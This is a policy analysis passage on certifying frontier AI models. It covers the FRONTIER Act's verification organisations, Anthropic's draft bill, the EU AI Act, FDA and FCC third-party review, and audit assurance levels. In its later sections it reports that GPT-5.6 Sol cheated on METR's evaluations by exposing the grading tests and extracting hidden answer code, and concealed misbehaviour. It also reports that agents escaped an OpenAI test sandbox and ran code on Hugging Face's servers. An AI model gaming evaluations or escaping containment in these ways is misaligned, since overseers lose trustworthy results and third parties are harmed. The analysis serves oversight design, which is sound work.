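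Registration comes closest to a condition for release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The statement lists names, addresses and owners, but doesn't cover whether the model is safe.

An IVO doesn't have to examine each new model before release. A developer could release a model one month after a favourable report and five months before the next. The IVO has continuing access, so it might already have seen the model. If it decides that new capabilities have invalidated its earlier finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days, but it can't delay the launch.

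A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would add the missing check before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The bill would impose steep daily fines on developers that did not comply.

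The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, which a check at release would miss. IVOs must assess risks from models that a company uses only internally, and the Secretary can suspend that use. Large developers must also send the government a summary of those risks, normally every three months. The duty to report any loss of control within 72 hours would have applied when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, even though nobody had died. But an order to halt the agents would have required a finding that deaths or damage on a catastrophic scale were impending.

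### Acting before the risk is imminent

Fathom, the nonprofit behind several state bills on IVOs, supports the FRONTIER Act but asks Congress to change it so that the government can push companies to close gaps in their precautions early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026).

In the viral filter case, the IVO had said in writing after 22 March that the developer's plan was inadequate, but the government had no clear power to make the developer repair the filter or restrict the model until the IVO found evidence of an imminent risk on 10 April. The word "imminent" is also hard to apply to biological weapons, because someone who has obtained instructions may need months to turn them into a virus. Secretaries might disagree about whether the risk becomes imminent as soon as the instructions leak or only when there is evidence of a laboratory.

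The European Commission already has powers to act earlier. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk, and the Commission does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

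Like the FRONTIER Act, the European law doesn't require approval before release. It also doesn't require a licensed private certifier, though the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. The Commission has stronger powers than the American Secretary would have, but no equivalent of an IVO that must report to it every six months, so it would have to find many problems with its own staff and experts.

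### A judge in place of the Secretary

Anthropic's draft bill would make stopping a model harder. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October report by Politico, describes independent evaluators that would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could not halt the model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order the suspension.

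Anthropic's draft sets the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but counts only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as murder and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register, whereas the House bill requires an IVO to convince the Under Secretary that its methods are adequate before it gets a licence.

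Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a halt difficult, and it has also experienced one. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the export controls on its two models lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. A provisional order under the House bill could last more than twice as long before any court could consider whether the evidence supported it. A judge who had to approve the order first might ask the government for its evidence on the first day.

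Judges can act within hours in urgent cases, so this safeguard need not cause a long delay if the government has its evidence ready. But the evidence may not be ready if an evaluator finished the alarming test only the night before. A possibly dangerous model would then stay on sale until the department persuaded the judge. Under the House bill, the Secretary could mistakenly stop a developer's safe model for up to 45 days. That seems a reasonable burden on the developer if the alternative could be an epidemic, but it depends on the Secretary using the power honestly.

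Both bills would restrict improvised action like the government's in June. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The House bill would make its own procedure the only lawful way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an order that bypassed it. The bill would also require the Secretary to send Congress a copy of any order within three days. An administration could try to avoid these rules by citing another ground, such as trade policy. If the order gave as few reasons as the June letter did, a court might first have to determine why the government had acted.

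CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz also have a competing draft.

### What would happen to state laws

Both the House bill and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 on transparency, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 on audits. States could no longer set their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

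The Illinois law is the closest of the three to the federal bill. Congress would replace Illinois's annual compliance audit with a similar one and add the IVO for the biggest companies. California and New York rely mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, so the federal bill would add an outside check that those states lack.

The bill would ban state rules as soon as it became law, but the federal duties would start later. Developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audit. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to retain one. If the first licence came nine months after enactment, a very large developer could go 21 months without an IVO. A transition clause that kept the state laws in force until the federal duties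 began would close this gap.

Democrats have mostly resisted overriding the states, while technology companies complain about the cost of following several sets of rules, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In June, Anthropic argued that states should keep all their lawmaking power unless Congress passed a strong law, CNA notes. Anthropic's draft bill is consistent with that position only if the law it proposes counts as strong.

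### Auditors by agreement

Companies have meanwhile volunteered for some outside scrutiny. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators, independent examiners who work inside a company, and committed Anthropic to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem during training, months before an annual auditor would arrive. But the evaluator would depend on the company for access and could not stop a release.

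The White House accord, which six companies signed later that month, also calls for outside auditors. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its one-page text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
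- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is closer to the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit than to an IVO's assessment, because the company decides what the controls are meant to do. An auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord also has no penalties and no supervising agency.

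According to the White House statement of 3 December, which CNA quotes, the outside auditors and internal teams are due by the end of December, and the minimum internal standards are due a month later. The companies would only "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

The auditors would therefore start work before the companies had committed to having minimum standards. The technical controls might not be ready either. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement, according to which the companies promised only "a roadmap and timeline" for those controls by the end of December. An auditor could usefully help design the controls, but it would later have to judge its own advice.

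Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord avoids common problems with licensing by letting companies choose auditors without a government licence. By the same reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's requirement for licensed IVOs is too heavy. The largest developers would need both an IVO and a yearly compliance auditor, and the two would examine some of the same records. Congress could reduce the duplication by letting one firm do both jobs.

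The Cato Institute also thinks the accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. A company that publicly promises an audit but doesn't carry it out could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues businesses that deceive the public. The commission would have a stronger case against a company that hired no auditor than against one whose auditor was undemanding. The institute also points out that the accord doesn't make clear when the government may intervene or what tools it may use, which the FRONTIER Act addresses in most detail.

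### The bill at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that they broke up the draft because it would have had to go through up to eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

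The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won both houses, and Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. According to the summary of that report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

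The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill that has not passed both houses by then will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. They will also lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces". Trahan could get a stricter bill through the House without Obernolte, but she would still need some Republicans to make it law.

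## Whether certification is faster than approval

Certification is appealing partly because the developer's wait before release looks short. But Guernsey's three working days begin only after the administrator has finished its own work, so they leave out part of the time before the fund can open, and the promoter mainly cares about that total.

### Two ways to measure the wait

The regulator's time runs from the day it receives a complete file to the day it decides. The total time starts when anyone outside the company begins examining the product and ends when the company has permission to sell it. A fast-track filing shortens the regulator's time, but it shortens the total time only if the certifier works faster than the regulator would have, or if the file would have sat in the regulator's queue.

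Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, and a proper examination takes six weeks whoever does it.

| Arrangement | Regulator's time | Total time | Permission to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency examines the model and decides | 42 days | 42 days | 12 April |
| A certifier examines the model, then the regulator decides in three days | 3 days | 45 days | 15 April |
| A certifier examines the model, then the regulator spends 30 days going over the work | 30 days | 72 days | 12 May |
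| A certifier does four of the six weeks' work during training, then the regulator decides in three days | 3 days | 45 days | 18 March |

Under the second arrangement the regulator works for only three days, but the developer gets permission three days later than if the regulator had done all the work itself. The last arrangement is the quickest for the developer because the certifier starts on 1 February, while the model is still in training, and a regulator that started then would save the same amount of time.

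### Medical devices: a shorter second stage

The FDA has long offered both routes for the same kind of product. To sell a device of low or moderate risk, an American company often has to file a 510(k), which argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The company can send the file to the FDA or, in some cases, to a private reviewer that the FDA has accredited under a programme Congress created in 1997.

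The private reviewer applies the FDA's criteria and asks the company to fix any gaps. It then sends the FDA the file, its review and a recommendation. If FDA staff need more information, they put the file on hold until the reviewer and the company have answered. By law, the FDA must make the final decision within 30 days, not counting holds.

The figures below combine FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) with FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The times are averages in days, and each fiscal year starts in October of the year before.

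| Fiscal year | FDA's time, private reviewer first | FDA's time, direct | Total time, private reviewer first | Total time, direct | Files, private reviewer first | Files, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31 | 75 | 158 | 141 | 77 | 3,857 |
| 2024 | 29 | 75 | 149 | 144 | 68 | 3,554 |
| 2025 | 41 | 76 | 141 | 141 | 67 | 3,966 |

The private route roughly halved the FDA's own review time, but companies waited as long for a decision as on the direct route, or slightly longer. The waits on both routes include the time companies spent answering questions. A few very slow files raise the averages (one took 743 days), but the medians don't clearly favour the private route either. The private route's medians were 109, 126 and 116 days. On the direct route, about 40% of decisions came within roughly 100 days and 60% within roughly 155, so the median was between those figures.

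This is a poor result for the private route, because it handles the simpler devices, which ought to go through faster. The average for fiscal 2026 is much lower, at 106 days, but it covers only the 28 files decided by the end of March out of 43 accepted. Quick files finish first, so the average will probably rise. The private route got faster between 2018 and 2022 but still missed a goal of 108 days, according to FDAnews' *FDA Misses 510(k) Third-Party Review Time Goal*.

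Direct review by the FDA hasn't been fast enough to compare well with third-party review. The agency missed its goal for total time on 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2024. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that analysts at BTIG put the average for clearances in the first half of 2026 at about 156 days, about a week longer than before.

Few companies have used the private route, which attracted fewer than 2% of files in each of the three years. Two of the nine reviewers handled 204 of the 212 files. The limited list of eligible devices and the reviewers' fees may partly explain the low use, but more companies would presumably have chosen the route if it had saved them months.

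Total review times were long partly because FDA staff routinely re-reviewed files for many types of device, as the agency admitted in a 2018 plan. Until 2017, the law fixed which devices were eligible for private review, and the list included complex ones that private reviewers handled badly. These reviewers also couldn't see the FDA's confidential databases, which showed its staff where similar devices had gone wrong. A frontier AI certifier could face the same handicap if the government kept threat intelligence, or results from rival developers' models, to itself.

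In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Try Again*, Rachael Hunt (2018), a lawyer who writes for an industry blog, took the plan as an admission that the programme had been "less than effective", which her readers already knew.

The plan aimed for at least 85% of files to need no substantive second review by the end of fiscal 2021. FDA staff would begin by re-reviewing every file from a new reviewer. If its work matched their own, they would accept a set number of files between audits, and increase that number as the reviewer proved reliable. One bad file could put the reviewer back under full re-review. Final guidance in 2020 repeated the aim of ending routine re-review, according to BioWorld's *FDA calls out elimination of re-review in third-party 510(k) final guidance*. A consultant's 2021 assessment for FDA mentions a checklist to help staff decide when a second review was necessary.

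The quarterly performance report doesn't include a re-review rate, so it cannot show whether the FDA met the target. Staff made at most about 0.3 requests for more information per file, which suggests that they accepted most files as they arrived. Yet the median file spent 27 or 28 days with the agency. Staff may have been checking carefully, or the file may have been waiting until the deadline approached.

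The private reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 files that had reached a final decision by March 2026. The FDA cleared 203 of them and found nine not substantially equivalent. The other 21 ended without a ruling, mostly because companies withdrew them. The lack of negative recommendations could mean the reviewers were lax, but it could also arise because reviewers work with a company until its file is good enough to send, and a company with a hopeless device may give up first. The FDA's refusal rate was also about the same on both routes, between 4% and 5%. Still, without the FDA's final decision, nine devices that the agency thought should not be sold would have reached the market.

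### Radio equipment: no second stage

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, also gave its certifiers the final decision. Phones, routers and many other devices that emit radio waves need a certificate before anyone can sell them in the US. A laboratory measures the device's emissions, and a telecommunications certification body, usually a private firm, reviews the results and grants the certificate.

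The FCC took about fifteen years to hand equipment authorization over to certification bodies. It designated the first 13 in June 2000, and manufacturers could then choose between them and the agency. *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedure*, a law firm's note from that month, says the FCC hoped to receive fewer applications and move staff to enforcement. Kelley Drye's *FCC Expands Role of Telecommunications Certification Bodies in Equipment Authorization Regime* describes the order of 30 December 2014 that completed the change. Once its rules took effect in 2015, certification bodies would process every application and the FCC would accept none.

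Demand grew while both routes were open. The FCC assigned 635 new grantee codes in 2001 and 1,275 in 2011. Each code identifies a company entering the system, so these figures count new applicants, not certificates, and one company may hold dozens of certificates. Private certifiers could hire engineers as the work increased, but the agency would have needed a larger budget.

*Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedure* (2000) predicted quicker approval. Nobody can compare the two routes on current products, because the FCC no longer takes applications. The FCC's process has one obvious advantage over the FDA's, since a manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a second decision after the certifier's.

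Radio devices suit this method because the FCC can state most of its limits as numbers that a laboratory can measure. Before its 2014 order, the agency kept a list of equipment that certifiers were not allowed to approve. They could approve other difficult devices under a procedure called "permit-but-ask", which FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015) explains. The certifier first asked the agency how to test the device, and before granting the certificate it had to confirm with the agency that it had taken the right measures. The 2014 order extended this procedure to everything on the list. The wait is therefore shortest for products that the agency already knows how to test. At present, that would exclude most of what matters about a frontier model.

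Giving up the second decision also made the FCC depend on the honesty of the laboratories. For years it accepted laboratories on technical ability without considering who owned them, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices*. In May 2025 it adopted rules against laboratories and certifiers controlled by governments or companies that the US considers security threats. The FCC reasoned that such owners could undermine both the approval system and national security.

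Most of the rules took effect on 8 September 2025, although the FCC delayed some provisions indefinitely. A certification body, laboratory or accreditation body loses its recognition if a prohibited entity owns, controls or directs it (FCC, 2025). Each must certify that no such entity does so, and disclose any owner with 5% or more of its shares or votes. The ban also covers the simpler route, in which a manufacturer declares that its own product complies. When FCC Chairman Brendan Carr announced action under the rules that month, he said that foreign adversaries should not own the laboratories that test devices for the US market.

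A laboratory can be dishonest even if its owner isn't hostile. The FCC has found that 33 device approvals relied on identical test reports from one laboratory, SLG-CPC, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed poor review procedures. Copying a report is much quicker than testing a device, so a regulator that judged laboratories by speed alone would have rated this one highly.

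The FCC now offers faster review to applicants who use laboratories it trusts. Rules published in May 2026 create a priority review for applications tested in the US or in places that have a mutual recognition agreement with the US (FCC, 2026). The agency's fact sheet, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), also describes changes to the checks on products already on sale and a confidential channel for industry insiders to report violations. A scheme for AI certifiers would need similar safeguards from the start, because a certifier with full access to a frontier model could steal it as well as misjudge it.

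### How long testers have had with AI models

Outside testers have had from a few days to several months with a frontier model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, whereas testers of GPT-4, released two years earlier, had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Also in April 2025, the evaluator METR published results for OpenAI's o3 model and warned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and that more effort might produce higher scores.

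Claude Fable 5 had heavier testing in 2026, with thousands of hours of work in the weeks before launch. The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 caps government access at 30 days, so a developer can offer less.

No published standard sets how long a serious assessment should take, and the time needed depends on what it covers. A computer can run a fixed set of hacking tasks in days. Experts trying to get round a model's safeguards will keep finding new ways to do it for as long as they keep working. A trial of whether a model helps untrained people with laboratory work takes weeks at least, because cells need time to grow. If the GPT-4 tester's experience is typical, testers given 30 days would miss some dangers that they would catch with more time, though today's testers have better tools and more practice.

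Developers release models quickly by comparison. The research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that a leading model kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. A three-day filing would take up little of that time. If a seven-week review began when the model was finished, and competitors did not have to wait too, about half of the leading models would lose their place before anyone could buy them.

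If every developer faced the same seven-week review, the order of releases would hardly change. Each model would reach the public about seven weeks later than it otherwise would, and the interval between one leading model and the next would stay the same. This delay is a real drawback, but it wouldn't grow with each release. People sometimes assume it would when they compare the length of a review with the pace of the industry.

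At the pace Epoch AI found, there would be roughly seven or eight new leading models a year, before counting smaller models and updates. An agency with one team that needed seven weeks for each review could barely handle the leading models. Everything else would join a queue, and the wait would lengthen every month. Private certifiers could help by hiring more teams, but they would be recruiting from the same small group of experts as the agency and the developers. Licensing five certifiers would therefore not create five times as many people who can test a model for help with biological weapons.

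### Saving time without weakening the check

Starting earlier saves the most time, so *Certified Safe* would settle which final tests to run during training. IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, or embedded evaluators, could also use their continuing access to do part of the assessment during training. The final version would still need its own tests, because developers add safeguards and change a model's behaviour late in development. An assessor who had worked on the model for months might complete those tests in two weeks instead of six, but might also be reluctant to tell the developer's staff, after working with them for so long, that their model can't be released.

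Assessors can also **reuse some earlier findings**. A data centre's security, the company's procedure for reporting incidents and the authority of its safety staff don't change with each model, so an annual examination could cover them. Results about what the previous model could do are much less useful, because developers build new models to do more. The FDA's 2018 plan relaxes checks on reviewers, and to some extent manufacturers, with good records. An AI regulator could do the same for certifiers, but doing it for developers would be riskier, because a company whose first three models were harmless may have made a dangerous fourth.

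A third way to save time is to review only substantial changes. Developers update their models often, and a full review of every correction would waste everyone's time. The American AI Security Act would require a new review only after a substantial modification. But it is hard to decide which changes are substantial. A developer could spend months improving how a model writes poetry without making it more dangerous, while a one-line change might switch off the filter for questions about viruses. The developer would know best which kind of change it had made, and would have a reason to call it minor.

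One solution is to run a short set of automated tests on every update and begin a full review only if the results worsen by a set amount. Under a procedure like the FCC's permit-but-ask, a certifier could clear an update on its own if the tests were familiar and the scores hardly changed, but it would have to ask the agency first if the model had a new ability or needed a new kind of test. Most updates would then go through in days, and the agency's few experts would spend their time on unfamiliar models.

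### What a delay costs and what it can prevent

A delay reduces the developer's sales and keeps users from using the model. These losses occur at every release, including the many that would have caused no serious harm, while the benefit comes only when a review prevents such harm. A review is therefore worth its delay if the chance that it prevents a disaster, multiplied by the harm the disaster would cause, is greater than the loss per day multiplied by the number of days.

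If each day of delay cost $10 million, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy, a seven-week delay would cost $490 million. If the worst likely outcome were $1 billion of damage, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the review would need about a 49% chance of preventing it to justify the delay, which no reviewer could promise. If the danger were an epidemic that cost $100 billion, a chance of about 0.5% would be enough. People who disagree about how long reviews should take are often disagreeing about which of these disasters is plausible.

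Whether a review catches a problem depends more on which tests are run than on how many days it lasts. The testers who missed the Fable jailbreak might have missed it again with another month of the same attacks, while a different group might have found it in an afternoon. Testers probably find the most in the first weeks of a review, and after that a regulator may gain more from adding new testers than from giving the existing ones more time.

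A delay can be useful even if the reviewers find nothing, because it gives defenders time for repairs. Seven weeks is long enough to fix a lot of software, provided the defenders get early access to the model and have staff to do the work. The developer could keep using the model internally in the meantime, so it would lose less from the delay.

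## Whether a certificate can show that a frontier model is safe to release

More time and testers help a certifier only if it knows what to look for. Guernsey's fund administrators mostly know this because the Guernsey Financial Services Commission tells them what to check, and a promoter who withholds the files is unlikely to get a certificate. To certify a frontier model in the same way, a certifier would need a standard precise enough that two competent certifiers would agree on the result, tests that measure what the standard specifies, and enough access to run them.

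### A standard that two certifiers would apply alike

A Guernsey administrator makes declarations about people, procedures and disclosure. Two administrators might disagree about a promoter with a few old complaints against him, but they would be reading the same records, and a GFSC inspector could later check the file to see whether anyone had called his former employer.

The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a harder task. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), they would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

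Suppose two IVOs examine the same model and get the same test results. Both expect it to bring $5 billion of benefits over the next year, and both think an epidemic started with its help would cost $1 trillion. The first IVO puts the chance of such an epidemic at one in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, so it finds the precautions adequate. The second puts the chance at one in 100, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, so it finds them inadequate. Neither IVO could prove the other wrong, because there are no past AI-assisted epidemics to count.

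The benchmark also becomes more lenient as a model becomes more useful. If both IVOs raised their estimate of the benefits to $20 billion, the second would accept the precautions too, although the danger to the public would be the same.

The bill leaves much of the method to the IVOs. Under the House text, each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods to the Under Secretary, who would decide whether to approve them and set minimum requirements for assessments. Supporters think this flexibility is a strength. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that writing perfect rules and then freezing them won't work because the technology moves faster than any law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute.

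Specific tests probably don't belong in the statute, since a hacking test written into law in 2024 would reveal little about a model released in 2026. But without them, two licensed IVOs could use different tests and produce results that nobody can compare. To prevent this, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations proposes a shared foundation for the various evaluation frameworks. The Under Secretary could provide one by requiring every IVO to run a small common set of tests alongside its own, and by replacing those tests as newer models make them obsolete.

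The person who signs an IVO's report would certify that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. These statements, like a Guernsey administrator's declarations, are about the signatory's own work. The conclusion about risk appears in the report as a professional judgement. An investigator who found a suppressed test result could prove that the certification was false, but it would be very hard to prove that a risk estimate of one in 1,000 was wrong.

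The bill also tries to hold IVOs responsible for their verdicts. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the benchmark, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. But unless a catastrophe occurred, the Under Secretary could show that a model had fallen short only by making the same uncertain estimates.

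A mistake in certifying a model can also harm people who have never heard of the model, whereas investors in a Qualifying Investor Fund accepted the risk of loss. Society therefore has less reason to tolerate a vague standard for models than for funds, even though a precise standard is harder to write for models.

### What a narrow standard leaves out

A certifier could avoid much of this difficulty by certifying a narrower claim. For example, it could confirm that a model scored below a set level on a specified test of knowledge about viruses, without estimating the odds of an epidemic. Another certifier could then repeat the test to check the result.

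*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, or protect AI companies more than people. As an example, it cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

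Industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and so may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A favourable IVO report under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would not show whether a model discriminates against certain job applicants. Congress can reasonably deal with catastrophes first, because lawsuits and refunds are a poor remedy for them.

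### When the score depends on how testers count cheating

A numerical standard helps only if the number is reliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. METR estimates it from the model's results on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

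GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model used code hidden in its interim submissions to expose the tests METR was using to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software, but noted that the wording of instructions can affect this rate.

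The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

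METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But the model might have managed the task honestly if it had tried, so this method could understate its ability. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at the intended work, though safety testers should also care about its ability to get round the rules. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

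If a published standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold by METR's usual method and well above it by either of the others. Even the usual method's interval includes 24 hours. Two careful certifiers could study the same test runs and sign opposite statements. To prevent this, the standard would also have to specify how certifiers count cheating and what they do when the interval crosses the threshold. A cautious regulator might use the top of the interval, but if certifiers discarded the cheating attempts, that would be 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

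METR still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible use of imperfect evidence. But a certificate based on the same reasoning would depend partly on the developer's own figures, and readers would need to know that.

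Better scoring would not show how a model behaves outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a system built around it, and then to several AI agents working together. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

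Tests can support useful statements about a model without supporting a general statement that it is safe. Mallen, for example, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not doing so for the sake of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce considers test results among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety.

### Hugging Face and the danger of the test itself

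GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* describes how agents running on that model and an unreleased one escaped the isolated environment of OpenAI's internal hacking evaluation and then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

The breach does not show that METR was wrong in June, because METR had mainly tried to measure how long a task the model could complete, not whether it would stay inside a test environment. METR's post had also reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. A customer who read the whole post would have had some warning that a pass mark alone would not have given. This is a good reason to publish a certifier's findings along with its verdict.

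The incident also shows that testing a model can itself cause harm, a risk fund administrators don't face when they telephone former employers. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a tester has to give it tools and something to attack, and an error in the setup can connect it to somebody's real system. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it knows its models far better than an outsider would. A certifier could make the same mistake, so whoever licenses certifiers would need to examine how they isolate their tests as well as how good the tests are.

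### What access lets an auditor conclude

Developers currently decide how much outside testers can see and for how long. Before OpenAI released Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms.

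METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about its risks. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

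The investigation after the Hugging Face breach also depended on the developer. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to models from OpenAI, and that the model it used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. A certifier's access therefore has to include computing resources, and ideally tools that don't come from the company it is examining.

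Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear how much a reader can rely on an audit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less of the company's account on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
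| 2: moderate | Several months; partial access to the system's inner workings, test logs, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
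| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

An auditor does not conclude at any of these levels that a model is safe. At the first level, it can report the results of its own tests but largely has to trust the company on everything else. At the second, it can check that the company ran its own tests as described and that customers are using the model the auditor examined. The two highest levels mainly deal with companies that hide things.

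The levels therefore show more about whether a developer's claims are true than about whether the model is safe enough to release. Greater access helps somewhat with the second question, because an auditor with months to work and access to the model's internals can find abilities that a three-week test would miss. But even an auditor with complete access to GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide how to count the cheating.

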